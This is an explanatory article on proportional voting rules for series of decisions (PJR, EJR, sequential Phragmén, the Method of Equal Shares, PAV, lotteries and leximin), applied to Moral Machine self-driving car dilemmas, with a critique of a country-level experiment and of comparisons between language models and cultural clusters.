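Proportional sharing requires a series of decisions because the outcome of a single crash can't be divided. Suppose 70% of voters want to spare a child and 30% want to spare two elderly people. Whatever the outcome, one group gets what it wanted and the other gets nothing. A lottery could divide the chances between the groups, but not the result. Over ten such crashes, the majority could get its way in seven and the minority in three.

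Increasing people's weight each time they lose isn't enough to guarantee groups a proportional share of decisions. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) shows that rules which set weights only by the number of losses can't guarantee even simple proportionality, which minimally requires that if each person always approves the same single outcome, each outcome wins a share of decisions proportional to its number of supporters.

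### What PJR and EJR promise

Real voters do change sides from one dilemma to the next, so a more general guarantee has to say what a group deserves when its members agree only some of the time. A group agrees in a round if there is an outcome that all its members approve. Suppose there are n voters, and a group S with |S| members agrees in t rounds. Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, define the group's demand as

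demand(S) = ⌊t × |S| / n⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The two main guarantees use this number differently:

- **PJR** (Proportional Justified Representation): in at least demand(S) rounds, at least one member of S approves the outcome. It can be a different member each time.
- **EJR** (Extended Justified Representation): at least one member of S has a utility of at least demand(S).

Both must hold for every possible group of voters. Weak PJR and Weak EJR make the same promises, but only to groups that agree in every round. For a cluster with 20% of the voters and a series of 100 rounds, they come to this:

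| Guarantee | Cluster agrees in all 100 rounds | Cluster agrees in 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak PJR | Some member approves the outcome in at least 20 rounds | Nothing |
| PJR | Some member approves the outcome in at least 20 rounds | Some member approves the outcome in at least 10 rounds |
| Weak EJR | One member approves at least 20 outcomes | Nothing |
| EJR | One member approves at least 20 outcomes | One member approves at least 10 outcomes |

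An example from Chandak and colleagues shows why it matters whether the same member benefits each time. Two of four voters approve outcome *a* in all eight rounds, so their demand is 8 × 2/4 = 4. The first also approves *b*, and the second also approves *c*. If *b* wins twice and *c* wins twice, PJR is satisfied, because four rounds have an outcome that at least one of them approves. But each voter approves the outcome in only two rounds, and EJR would require at least one of them to approve it in four.

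EJR still guarantees nothing for the rest of the group. Borodin and Lueger point out that some members of a large, united group can end up with a utility of only 1. Other work looks at protecting individual voters directly. One of Lackner's original requirements limits how long any voter can go without an outcome they approve, and *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) studies how far a rule can limit each voter's total losses.

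PJR has another weakness when there are only two outcomes and each voter approves one of them, as in most Moral Machine dilemmas. If a group's members split, some of them must approve the winner, and that round counts towards the group's demand. The cluster that agrees in 50 of 100 rounds splits in the other 50, so it could lose every round in which it agrees and PJR would still hold. EJR isn't much stricter here, since one member approving the winner in ten of the split rounds would be enough.

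PJR guarantees more to a more united cluster. If the cluster agrees in 90 rounds, its demand is 18, and the ten rounds in which it splits count towards those 18. PJR therefore guarantees that the cluster gets its preferred outcome in at least eight of the rounds in which it agrees.

### Sequential Phragmén

In 1894, the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed a method for electing members of parliament, which Lackner and Maly adapted to repeated voting. The method gives each voter a number, called a load, which rises when the voter gets an outcome they approve.

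1. All voters start with a load of 0.
2. Each decision creates one new unit of load, to be divided among voters who approve the chosen outcome.
3. For each available outcome, the rule works out how low it could keep the highest load among those who would share the new unit.
4. It picks the outcome with the lowest such level and updates the loads.

For an outcome c, the level is

level(c) = min over groups G of c's supporters of (1 + total load of G) / |G|.

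The minimum is there because supporters of the same outcome can have different loads. Chandak and colleagues compare this to pouring one unit of water over columns of different heights. The water fills the space above the shortest columns first, and columns taller than the final water level get none.

Suppose seven voters always want one outcome and three always want the other. Majority voting gives the seven all ten rounds. Under Phragmén, a win adds 1/7 to the load of each majority voter, or 1/3 to the load of each minority voter:

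| Round | Majority's load if it wins | Minority's load if it wins | Winner | Loads afterwards (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | Majority | 0.14, 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | Majority | 0.29, 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | Minority | 0.29, 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | Majority | 0.43, 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | Majority | 0.57, 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Minority | 0.57, 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Majority | 0.71, 0.67 |
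| 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | Majority | 0.86, 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Majority (tie) | 1.00, 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.00 | Minority | 1.00, 1.00 |

The majority wins seven rounds and the minority three. If the tie in round 9 went to the minority, the majority would win round 10 and the totals would be the same. Everyone finishes with a load of 1, so the pattern would repeat from round 11.

The order of the rounds alone determines which ones the minority wins. The minority wins the third and sixth even if it cares far more about the fourth.

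### The Method of Equal Shares and Proportional Approval Voting

With n voters and T rounds, the Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget of 1 and charges n/T for each decision. Supporters of an outcome split its price equally, except that a voter who can't afford an equal share pays whatever they have left. In each round, the rule picks the outcome for which the largest individual payment is smallest. If no outcome's supporters can afford the price, the method stops, and another rule has to decide the remaining rounds.

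With ten voters and ten rounds, each decision costs 1. Majority members would pay 1/7 each for their outcome, and minority members 1/3 each for theirs. The majority's outcome is cheaper per voter, so it wins the first seven rounds. By then the majority's members have no money left, and the minority wins the last three. The total is again 7 to 3, but the minority waits until round 8 for its first win.

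Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) looks at the whole series at once. A voter's first approved outcome adds 1 to the score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The rule picks the series of decisions with the highest total:

score = Σ over voters of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/U),

where U is the voter's utility. In the example, only the number of rounds each side wins matters:

| Rounds won (majority, minority) | PAV score |
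|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 20.50 |
| 8, 2 | 23.53 |
| 7, 3 | 23.65 |
| 6, 4 | 23.40 |

Giving the majority an eighth round would add 7 × 1/8 = 0.875 to the score, but taking away the minority's third round would subtract 3 × 1/3 = 1. PAV therefore gives the majority seven rounds. The score is the same whichever three rounds the minority wins.

Finding the best series is NP-hard, so it can take impractically long when there are many voters and rounds. A faster version starts with any series and changes one decision at a time, making only changes that raise the score by at least n/T², until none are left.

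### What each rule guarantees

All three rules split the simple example in the same way, but they differ in what they guarantee and in how much they need to know about the future. Chandak and colleagues prove most of these results:

| Rule | Must know in advance | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
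| PAV, including the faster version | Every round's outcomes and votes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The proof that Phragmén satisfies PJR works by adding up loads. In the example, suppose the minority had won only two of the ten rounds. Its members would have a total load of 2, so winning another round would bring them to at most (2 + 1)/3 = 1 each. Phragmén always picks the outcome with the lowest level, so it could never have raised a majority voter above 1. The seven majority voters would therefore have a total load of at most 7. But they would have won the other eight rounds, which gives them a total load of 8. This is a contradiction, so the minority must have won at least three rounds.

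The general proof has the same structure. Suppose a group with a demand of ℓ agrees in t rounds, but in fewer than ℓ rounds does any member approve the outcome. Then the group lost at least t − ℓ + 1 of the rounds in which it agreed, and outsiders must carry that much load. By the same argument as before, no outsider can have taken on more than ℓ/|S| in those rounds, so together they carry at most

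(n − |S|) × ℓ/|S| = nℓ/|S| − ℓ ≤ t − ℓ,

which is too little. The last step holds because a group with a demand of ℓ has at least ℓn/t members.

Phragmén can fail Weak EJR when voters approve several outcomes. In one example, there are ten voters and ten rounds, and each voter's preferences stay the same throughout. Three voters approve *a* and *b*, four approve *a* and *c*, two approve *b* and *c*, and one approves only *b*. The rule alternates between *a* and *b*, so the first three voters approve all ten decisions and everyone else approves five. Six of the ten voters agree on *c*, so Weak EJR requires at least one of them to approve six decisions, but each approves only five.

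The Method of Equal Shares fails PJR because it can keep a minority waiting until its members no longer agree. Suppose a united group of 70 voters opposes a united group of 30 in the first seven of ten rounds. In the last three, the 70 still agree, but the 30 all want different outcomes. The 70 win the first seven rounds and run out of money. The 30 still have their whole budgets, but a decision costs 10 and none of them can pay alone. The method stops, and most ways of completing it give the last three rounds to the 70 as well. The minority wins nothing, although its demand is ⌊7 × 0.3⌋ = 2 rounds. Phragmén would have given it the third and sixth rounds, while it was still united.

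### Deciding as cases arrive

A car's rule has to decide each crash case as it arises. PAV can't do this because it requires information about later cases to decide the first. The Method of Equal Shares requires the number of cases in advance, and a wrong estimate can leave a minority with nothing. If designers planned for 20 rounds in the seven-against-three example, each decision would cost 0.5 and the majority could afford the first 14. If only ten rounds took place, the majority would win them all.

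Phragmén's rule needs no forecast of later cases, so its guarantee holds whenever the series ends. According to Borodin and Lueger, it is the only known rule that satisfies proportional justified representation (PJR) while deciding each case as it arrives.

We can't get EJR in the same way. Elkind and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee it without knowing future votes, even if the rule knows the number of rounds. Their argument works with eight voters and eight rounds:

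1. In the first four rounds, every voter wants a different outcome. A single voter always agrees with themselves, so each has a demand of 8 × 1/8 = 1. The best the rule can do is to give four of the voters one win each.
2. In the last four rounds, those four voters all want the same outcome. The other four still want different outcomes from everybody else.
3. The four who haven't won yet each need a win, which takes up all four remaining rounds.
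4. The four earlier winners have now agreed in four rounds and are half the electorate, so their demand is 4 × 4/8 = 2. Each of them has a utility of only 1, which violates EJR.

A rule with access to the later votes would have given the first four rounds to the voters who never agree with anyone and the last four to the united group. But the votes in the first four rounds don't show who will unite, so the voters the rule favours early could be the ones who unite later.

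This proof uses eight outcomes in a round, so it doesn't settle what is possible when every crash has only two. It also leaves open whether a rule with no advance information could satisfy Weak EJR. Chandak and colleagues show that finding such a rule would solve a well-known open problem about electing committees.

Designers could avoid the need for foresight by listing types of dilemma in advance and using PAV to decide each type. The decisions on the list would satisfy EJR, but the decisions in actual crashes might not. If the types that the minority won rarely came up on the road, the minority would still lose nearly every case.

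Phragmén's rule is difficult to use in cars because it depends on a record of loads from earlier decisions. In the first round all loads are 0, so the rule picks the outcome with the most approvals. If each car kept its own record, it would probably never face a second such crash, so the fleet would follow the majority every time. To give groups a proportional share of decisions, all cars would need to use one record, updated after each crash and available to the next car within moments.

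### Groups without names, and groups that seldom agree

PJR and EJR apply to every set of voters, so nobody has to decide beforehand which minorities count. This is an advantage over giving votes to clusters, where the result depends on who drew the boundaries. Suppose 255 of 1,000 voters always spare the old. Over 100 dilemmas about age, their demand is 25 decisions, even if they are spread evenly across countries, religions and income groups. Phragmén tracks only each voter's load, so it doesn't need to identify the group. But it needs accurate models of individuals, because a single model per country would hide these 255 voters.

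When a rule doesn't name the groups it protects, there are very many to check. Three clusters that vote as blocs can form only seven groups, including each cluster alone. The number roughly doubles with each extra voter, and 1,000 voters can form more groups than a computer could ever list. Elkind and colleagues prove that checking whether a given series of decisions satisfies EJR is coNP-complete, even with two outcomes per round, which means no known method is fast in all cases.

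A minority whose members rarely agree gets little from either guarantee. A group with 20% of the voters that agrees in only four of 100 rounds has a demand of ⌊0.8⌋ = 0, and it would have to agree in five to be owed anything. Part of a group can have a larger demand than the whole. If half of this group's members agree in every round, that half is 10% of the voters and has a demand of 10.

*Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) shows that a seemingly more generous rule, giving a group its full share as soon as it agrees on something, can lead to conflicting promises. In the paper's example, 12 voters take part in six rounds. In the first round, they form three groups of four, each wanting a different outcome. In the other five, every voter wants something different.

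Suppose any two voters, a sixth of the electorate, could claim one of the six decisions by agreeing just once. The first decision satisfies one group of four. In each of the other groups, at most one person could go without a win, because two people without one would have a valid claim. At least six people would therefore need a win in the remaining five rounds, but each round can satisfy only one person, so not all valid claims could be met.

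Chandak and colleagues prove a similar result for PJR itself. If the group size needed for a given number of decisions is reduced by any fixed fraction of the number of voters per decision, then in some cases no series of decisions satisfies every group's claim.

When each round has only two outcomes, all three rules guarantee a cluster with 20% of the voters 20 of 100 decisions if it agrees in at least 20 rounds, rather than in all 100. But as with ordinary PJR, the rounds in which the cluster splits count towards those 20 decisions. If it agrees in 90 rounds, it is therefore guaranteed ten of those 90 instead of eight.

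Phillips and colleagues also found two guarantees that are stronger than EJR and can always be satisfied if the rule knows all the votes in advance. One of them, EJR+, also counts rounds in which only part of a group agrees. Suppose all 30 members of a group, out of 100 voters, agree in just one round, but at least 20 of them agree in each of 50 rounds, though not always the same 20. EJR's guarantee for the whole group is ⌊1 × 0.3⌋ = 0. Under EJR+, the group must either win the round in which all 30 agree or have a member whose utility is at least ⌊50 × 20/100⌋ = 10.

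The other guarantee, full justified representation (FJR), takes compromises within a group into account. Suppose a group controlled a proportional share of some set of rounds, even the least convenient ones, and could secure a certain number of decisions that each member approves of. FJR requires that at least one member approve of at least that many decisions in the actual result.

EJR+ is also easier to check than EJR. Phillips and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for checking it, so the work grows manageably with the number of voters. Any series that passes also satisfies EJR. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) focuses on EJR+ partly for this reason. If a designer can decide a list of dilemmas in advance, the faster version of PAV also satisfies EJR+, provided its threshold for changing a decision is below 1/T² instead of n/T², so that it makes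 much smaller improvements too.

### When uncontested cases use up a minority's share

PJR and EJR count every outcome a voter approves, including those that everybody approves, so a minority can lose every contested decision without either guarantee being violated. Suppose the same seven and three voters face 12 rounds. They all agree in every third round, and the two groups are opposed in the other eight. The minority's demand is ⌊12 × 0.3⌋ = 3, and the four unanimous decisions already exceed it, so majority voting satisfies both guarantees even though the minority loses all eight contested rounds.

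| Rule | Contested rounds the minority wins, out of 8 | Minority's utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0 | 4 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0 | 4 |
| PAV | 1 | 5 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 2 | 6 |

Phragmén does no better than majority voting. After two contested rounds, majority voters have a load of 0.29 and minority voters have none, so the minority would win if the next round were contested. But the next round is unanimous, and its unit of load goes mostly to the voters with the lowest loads. Everyone ends up at 0.30, and the minority loses its advantage. This repeats every three rounds, however long the series lasts.

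The Method of Equal Shares does better because a unanimous decision normally costs everyone the same. The minority keeps most of its budget and can buy the last two contested rounds after the majority's budget has run out.

One of Lackner's requirements, independence of uncontroversial decisions, is that unanimous rounds should have no effect on the others. If Phragmén's method left the loads unchanged after each unanimous round, the minority in the example would win the third and sixth of the eight contested rounds.

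That would work for a few clusters voting as blocs, which often agree. But a million individual voters are hardly ever unanimous, and a decision with 99% approval would wipe out a minority's claim in much the same way. A designer who wanted to share out contested cases would have to decide how much disagreement makes a case contested.

### Free-riding

Rules that compensate people for losing give them a reason to pretend they lost, which researchers call free-riding. Suppose three voters all want the same outcome in round 1 and three different outcomes in round 2. Under Phragmén's rule, each has a load of 1/3 after round 1, and a tie-break decides round 2. A voter who would lose the tie-break can pretend to want something else in round 1. The shared favourite still wins, but only the other two voters take on any load, so the voter who misreported wins round 2 and gets what they want in both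 rounds instead of one.

Borodin and Lueger show that under Phragmén, voters who care only about the current round cannot gain by lying. Voters may still lie to gain in later rounds. In the worst case, a single dishonest voter can reduce what PJR secures for a group by an amount that grows with the number of rounds.

Virtual democracy makes free-riding harder, though perhaps not impossible. People answer questions once, and models trained on their answers vote on their behalf. To free-ride, someone would have to train their model to reject outcomes that will win anyway, without knowing which cases will arise. The same model might then vote against what they want in a close case.

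Researchers disagree about whether a proportional rule could remove the temptation altogether. Chandak and colleagues argue that none can, citing a proof for the special case where voters' preferences never change. Borodin and Lueger treat the general claim as an unproved conjecture.

They do show that a very simple rule, Serial Dictator, comes close. Voters take turns, and whoever's turn it is picks an outcome they approve. Voters gain nothing by lying, since their votes count only on their own turns. The rule satisfies PJR except for a shortfall that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. According to Phillips and colleagues, the shortfall disappears if everyone approves at least one outcome per round and the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of voters. In the seven-against-three example, giving each voter one turn splits the decisions exactly 7 to 3.

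However, Serial Dictator's decisions don't depend on how many people support an outcome. A lone voter who wanted to save a cat instead of five children would get their way when their turn came. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, Serial Dictator produced lower average utility than any other rule they tested. With 1.3 million voters, a group whose members all came late in the order could also wait through hundreds of thousands of crashes for its first turn.

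## Testing pooled and proportional rules on Moral Machine responses

The guarantees of proportional rules cover the worst case, so they don't show how much the rules would change decisions when applied to real moral preferences. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026) tested this on the Moral Machine data by comparing proportional rules with ordinary voting and with a single model trained on answers from every country. The proportional rules made the results slightly more equal, but only on options that the team had picked because countries disagreed about them.

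### How the experiment worked

Thirteen answers per visitor are too few to model individuals accurately, so the team treated each country as one voter and included the 197 countries with more than 100 samples. "Samples" probably means choices, since only 130 countries had 100 respondents. If so, a country could qualify with about eight visitors.

It is unclear how much data a typical country model had. In a 2024 summary for the website AIhub, Chandak and colleagues give an average of about 200 comparisons per country. Dividing all 39.61 million choices by 197 countries gives about 201,000, so the word "thousand" may be missing from the summary.

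The experiment had five steps:

1. Fit a Plackett–Luce model to each country's answers. The model gives every outcome x a utility u(x), and the probability of choosing x from a set is e^u(x) divided by the sum of e^u(y) over every outcome y in the set.
2. Train one combined model on 100 samples from each country, 19,700 in total, so that countries with many visitors don't dominate it.
3. Create 100 rounds with 100 options each, where an option is one possible outcome of a crash.
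4. Let each country's model approve the option it scores highest.
5. Run each voting rule on these approvals. The combined model doesn't vote and simply picks its own favourite.

The team ran this 1,000 times with options drawn at random from a pool of 240,000, then repeated it using only the 500 options that the country models ranked most differently.

The test included Phragmén, the Method of Equal Shares, PAV and two of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus. These two rules favour voters who have done badly so far, but neither guarantees PJR or EJR. Approval voting picks the option with the most approvals in each round. Round Robin is another name for Serial Dictator.

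### What the rules achieved

The study defines a country's utility as the share of rounds in which it approved the decision. It reports the average, the 25th percentile (the level that a quarter of countries fail to exceed) and the Gini coefficient:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Uᵢ − Uⱼ| / (2n × Σᵢ Uᵢ).

For example, suppose seven voters always disagree with three others. If the seven win every round, the Gini coefficient is 0.30 and average utility is 0.70. If the two sides split the rounds 7 to 3, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.14 and average utility to 0.58.

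These are the results for the 500 high-disagreement options, averaged over the 1,000 runs:

| Rule | Average utility | 25th percentile | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Combined model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| PAV | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
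| Perpetual Consensus | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Round Robin | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The proportional rules have modestly lower Gini coefficients, 0.15 compared with 0.16 or 0.17, though Chandak and colleagues describe them as "much smaller". Compared with approval voting, PAV raises utility at the 25th percentile by about 8% and lowers average utility by about 8%. Phragmén raises utility at the 25th percentile by 6% and lowers the average by 10%.

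The first two columns are also inconsistent. If a quarter of countries had a utility of 0.36 or less under approval voting, the other three quarters would need to average about 0.99 for the overall average to reach 0.83. Those countries would then favor the same option in almost every round, and Round Robin would pick that option whenever one of them had a turn, so Round Robin's average should be well above 0.48. The team may have rescaled the averages, so comparing rules within a column is safer than combining columns.

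The combined model chose the same option as approval voting in 87% of rounds, or 84% in the March 2025 version of the paper. Two rules choosing at random would agree 1% of the time. The combined model's agreement with the five proportional rules was lower, ranging from 61% for Perpetual Consensus to 76% for PAV.

Training on equal numbers of answers from each country did not merge their views even roughly in proportion, which fits what Feffer and colleagues found in theory for averaged preferences. A country that disagrees with most of the others can still be outvoted when each contributes the same number of answers.

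### When the choice of rule mattered

With random options, the choice of rule hardly mattered, except that Round Robin did much worse, presumably because it misses compromises. The country models already agreed on most of these options. The team also varied the number of options and how many each country approved:

| Options in each round | Each country approves | 25th percentile, approval voting → PAV | Gini, approval voting → PAV |
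|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random | Its favourite | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| 50 high-disagreement | All above its average | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| 50 high-disagreement | Its top two | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| 100 high-disagreement | Its favourite | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| 200 high-disagreement | Its top two | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.17 |

The benefit is largest when there are many options and each country approves few of them. Even then it is small, and it appears only for options from the most divisive 0.2% of the pool.

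Proportional rules can make more difference in other electorates. Chandak and colleagues simulated 20 voters as clusters of points in a square, with 20 options scattered around them in each of 50 rounds. Each voter approved the nearest option and any others up to 1.5 times as far away. The team also used anonymous records of US general election ballots from 2020 and 2022, treating each office or ballot measure as a round. The Shasta County data cover 41 voting districts, averaging 32 issues and 1,682 voters each, and the Colorado data cover 169 sets of ballots from 14 counties.

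| Electorate | Average utility, approval voting → PAV | 25th percentile | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two thirds against one third | 0.49 → 0.44 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.41 → 0.20 |
| Simulated, groups of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.17 |
| Simulated, 80% against 20% | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.13 → 0.28 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Simulated, 60% and 40%, with similar views | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.19 |
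| Shasta County, California | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.16 |
| Colorado, 14 counties | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.24 → 0.20 |

The ballots are the more informative comparison, because the voters are real individuals and many of the issues are yes-or-no questions. PAV cut inequality by about a quarter in Shasta County and a sixth in Colorado, with almost no loss of average utility. Phragmén, which doesn't need the votes in advance, reduced the Gini coefficient further, to 0.14 in Shasta County and 0.17 in Colorado, but lowered average utility slightly more.

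So proportional rules can help when the voters are people who regularly disagree. The small effect in the Moral Machine test could mean moral views differ less than political ones, or it could result from using countries as voters.

### Problems with the test

Using countries as voters hides disagreement within each country. Suppose that in each of ten countries, 60% of people always spare the young and 40% always spare the old. Every country model would favour the young, so every rule, including a proportional one, would spare the young, and the Gini coefficient across countries would be 0. Across people, it would be 0.40. A proportional rule with people as voters could lower that to 0.09.

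The high-disagreement options may also exaggerate the differences between countries. A model fitted to 100 answers will have large errors, which make it rank some options differently from other models. The team chose the 500 options using the same models that later supplied the votes, so some of the disagreement may be noise. A proportional rule would then be dividing decisions partly according to estimation errors.

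A choice among 100 options also differs greatly from the two-option dilemmas that visitors answered. With 100 options, a rule may be able to select a compromise that several groups accept, while with two it can only decide some cases for one side and some for the other. When each country approves only its favourite, a country that ranks the winner second and one that ranks it last count as equally dissatisfied.

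Neither version of the paper breaks the results down by cluster, so it is unclear whether the bottom quarter, about 49 countries, is the Eastern cluster. That cluster also has about a quarter of the countries in the original analysis, but the bottom quarter could just as well be countries with very few visitors, whose poorly fitted models seldom agree with any others.

The team doesn't claim much for the test. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters calls the test's results "preliminary evidence". The 2026 paper says that self-driving cars aren't a promising use for these rules, and that the dataset was convenient for comparison with earlier work.

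### A better test

A replication could use the existing data to address these problems, because the Moral Machine recorded which answers came from the same visitor. Peters points out that testing proportional rules on language-model training would first require a dataset with that information.

1. Use ordinary two-outcome dilemmas, in roughly the mix that cars would face. Report a high-disagreement set separately, and choose it with models fitted to different visitors from those who vote.
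2. Make people the voters. Draw several thousand visitors, with each country's share set first by population and then equally, and estimate their preference vectors with a method that allows for groups inside a country.
3. Compare majority voting, the average vector, a combined model and the proportional rules on the same cases. Repeat this with the cases in different orders, since Phragmén's decisions depend on the order.
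4. Audit the contested cases by cluster, by country and by group of like-minded people. With 1,000 contested cases, a winning share of 25% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points if the cases were independent.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with fresh samples of visitors to see how much the results vary.

Adding a simulated minority with known preferences would also help. The researchers could make 25% of the electorate simulated visitors who always spare the old, and give each of them 13 answers, like everyone else. In a series of age dilemmas where all other voters spare the young, Phragmén should decide about 25 of every 100 cases the minority's way. If it decided only ten that way, the likely cause would be the preference models, which may have pulled unusual voters towards the average before any vote. Peters raises a similar concern about language models, where proportionality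 might go "missing" while developers fit the preference model or train on it.

If the rules still barely differed with people as voters instead of country models, that would be good evidence that the choice of rule matters little for these dilemmas. A large difference would mean that the country models had left out most of the conflict.

### Language models and country profiles

Developers also train language models on pooled human judgements. Several studies gave these models Moral Machine dilemmas and compared their answers with people's to see whose moral views the models reproduce.

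*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* reports that larger models tend to come closer to the human average, with the gap following a power law: each doubling in model size shrinks it by about the same percentage. However, a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), cites a 2024 study by Takemoto in which models shared people's broad preferences but exaggerated them, applying them almost deterministically. A model that spared the young in every age dilemma would have an AMCE of 1, compared with 0.49 for the site's visitors.

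The match with individual countries is weaker. The largest comparison is MultiTP, a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues that extended the dilemmas to 107 languages and tested 19 language models. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that MultiTP found only weak agreement with countries' preferences for most of the models. This is consistent with the work on model size, since a model can approach the world average without following the differences between countries. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

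Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country isn't a reliable fix. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* warns that a single persona overshoots and reflects whichever person the prompt's writer had in mind, and that a country has no single set of values. Prompting in a country's language has a similar problem, because languages don't match the cultural clusters.

If a model's answers resembled one cluster's profile more than the others', the other two clusters may have been outvoted in training, but the resemblance could also have other causes.

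A model can be closest to a cluster only because its preferences are unusually strong or weak. Suppose the age AMCEs of the Eastern, Western and Southern clusters were 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55. A model with an AMCE of 0.95 would be closest to the Southern cluster, whatever data it had learned from, because that cluster has the strongest preference. A model that answered at random would have an AMCE of about 0 and would be closest to the Eastern cluster. Researchers should also check whether a model ranks the trade-offs in the same order as the cluster and sides with it in contested cases.

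Near-certain answers don't prove that a model follows majority rule. Majority voting would turn a 74.5% preference for sparing the young into a decision to spare them every time, but a model that learned the 74.5% correctly would also spare them every time if it always gave its most probable answer.

Safety training can also change the answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares specially trained agents with the pooled human judgements. Models often refused to answer the dilemmas in early tests, and the paper notes that safety-oriented training had already influenced commercial models such as GPT-4o. A developer's policy against ranking lives by age could move a model towards the Eastern profile even if no Eastern raters were involved.

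A group can be outvoted in training only if its judgements are in the training data and conflict with other people's. Published comparisons of models with country profiles examine only the finished model, so they can't establish either condition. A direct test would train copies of one model on judgements from two known groups, with the smaller group supplying 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and count the contested cases that group wins in each copy. If it won almost none at any of these sizes, but nearly all once it supplied more than half the data, the majority would be outvoting the minority. If its wins rose in line with its share, training would be combining the two views proportionally. If its share made no difference, the model's answers would be coming from another source, such as the text it learned from before anyone rated its outputs.

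## Protecting minorities by lottery, strength of preference or a guaranteed minimum

If seven voters always oppose three others, Phragmén's rule gives the three voters three rounds out of ten, provided all cars share a record of past decisions. A lottery can give them the same share on average without a record. Other rules guarantee every voter a minimum, or let voters put more weight on the rounds they care about most.

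### Drawing one voter at random

Random dictatorship picks one voter by lot and follows that person's preferences. If designers hold a single draw and install the result in every car, the three voters have a 30% chance of winning all ten rounds and a 70% chance of winning none. If each crash has its own draw, they win three rounds on average, but the number varies:

| Rounds the minority wins | Probability |
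|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 1 | 12.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 70.0% |
| 5 or more | 15.0% |

Luck matters less in a longer series. Over 1,000 rounds, there is about a 95% chance that the minority wins between 270 and 330.

Feffer and colleagues point out that voters have no reason to lie under this rule. A voter's report has no effect unless the draw picks that voter, in which case it alone decides the outcome. The majority also cannot cancel the minority's weights, as it can under averaging, because the rule never combines the two groups' weights.

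The economist Richard Zeckhauser noted another advantage, which Feffer and colleagues also report. Moving a vote from one outcome to another shifts the chances of each by a fixed amount. With ten voters, one person changing sides shifts them by ten percentage points, whether the split was 7 to 3 or 5 to 5. Under majority voting, the same change usually has no effect on the result but occasionally determines it.

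A lottery is also easy to put in a car, because each car can run its own draw without a shared record, a forecast of later crashes or a list of groups. The odds still depend on whether the draw is among residents or countries. The Eastern cluster would be picked in 63% of draws among residents but only 25% of draws among countries.

One practical weakness of a lottery is that the car acts on a single person's preference model, which is based on only about 14 answers. Averaging the models across voters cancels out much of their error, but a lottery leaves the chosen model's error in the decision.

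The usual objection to lotteries is that they leave too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues cite the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who called such lotteries "unattractive" for this reason and because they ignore everyone except the person drawn. Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions", and Feffer and colleagues suggest that decisions about the ethics of self-driving cars may be among these.

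The complaint that a lottery leaves out everyone but the winner is strongest when a single draw decides the whole rule. If each crash has its own draw, every group gets close to its share over thousands of crashes, but whether a particular child lives still depends on the draw.

Participants in Paulo and colleagues' study usually preferred a random rule to a choice based on personal characteristics, but that rule chose randomly between victims. A lottery among voters could pick someone who thinks a homeless person's life matters less, and the car would then kill the homeless person for that reason.

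### Guaranteeing a minimum

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, study series of decisions in which each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the individual outcomes. Two of the rules they examine choose the outcomes for the whole series based on these totals. The leximin rule maximises the total utility of the worst-off person, then that of the second worst-off, and so on. The Nash welfare rule maximises the product of everyone's total utilities.

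With seven voters against three, and one unit of utility for each round won, the possible splits compare as follows:

| Rounds won (majority, minority) | Worst-off voter's utility | Product of all ten utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 2 | 2 | 16.8 million |
| 7, 3 | 3 | 22.2 million |
| 6, 4 | 4 | 17.9 million |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 9.8 million |

Leximin splits the rounds equally, which gives the minority more than its 30% share. The minority would get five rounds whatever its size, even if it were one voter against a million. Average utility is 5 rounds per voter, down from 7 under majority voting.

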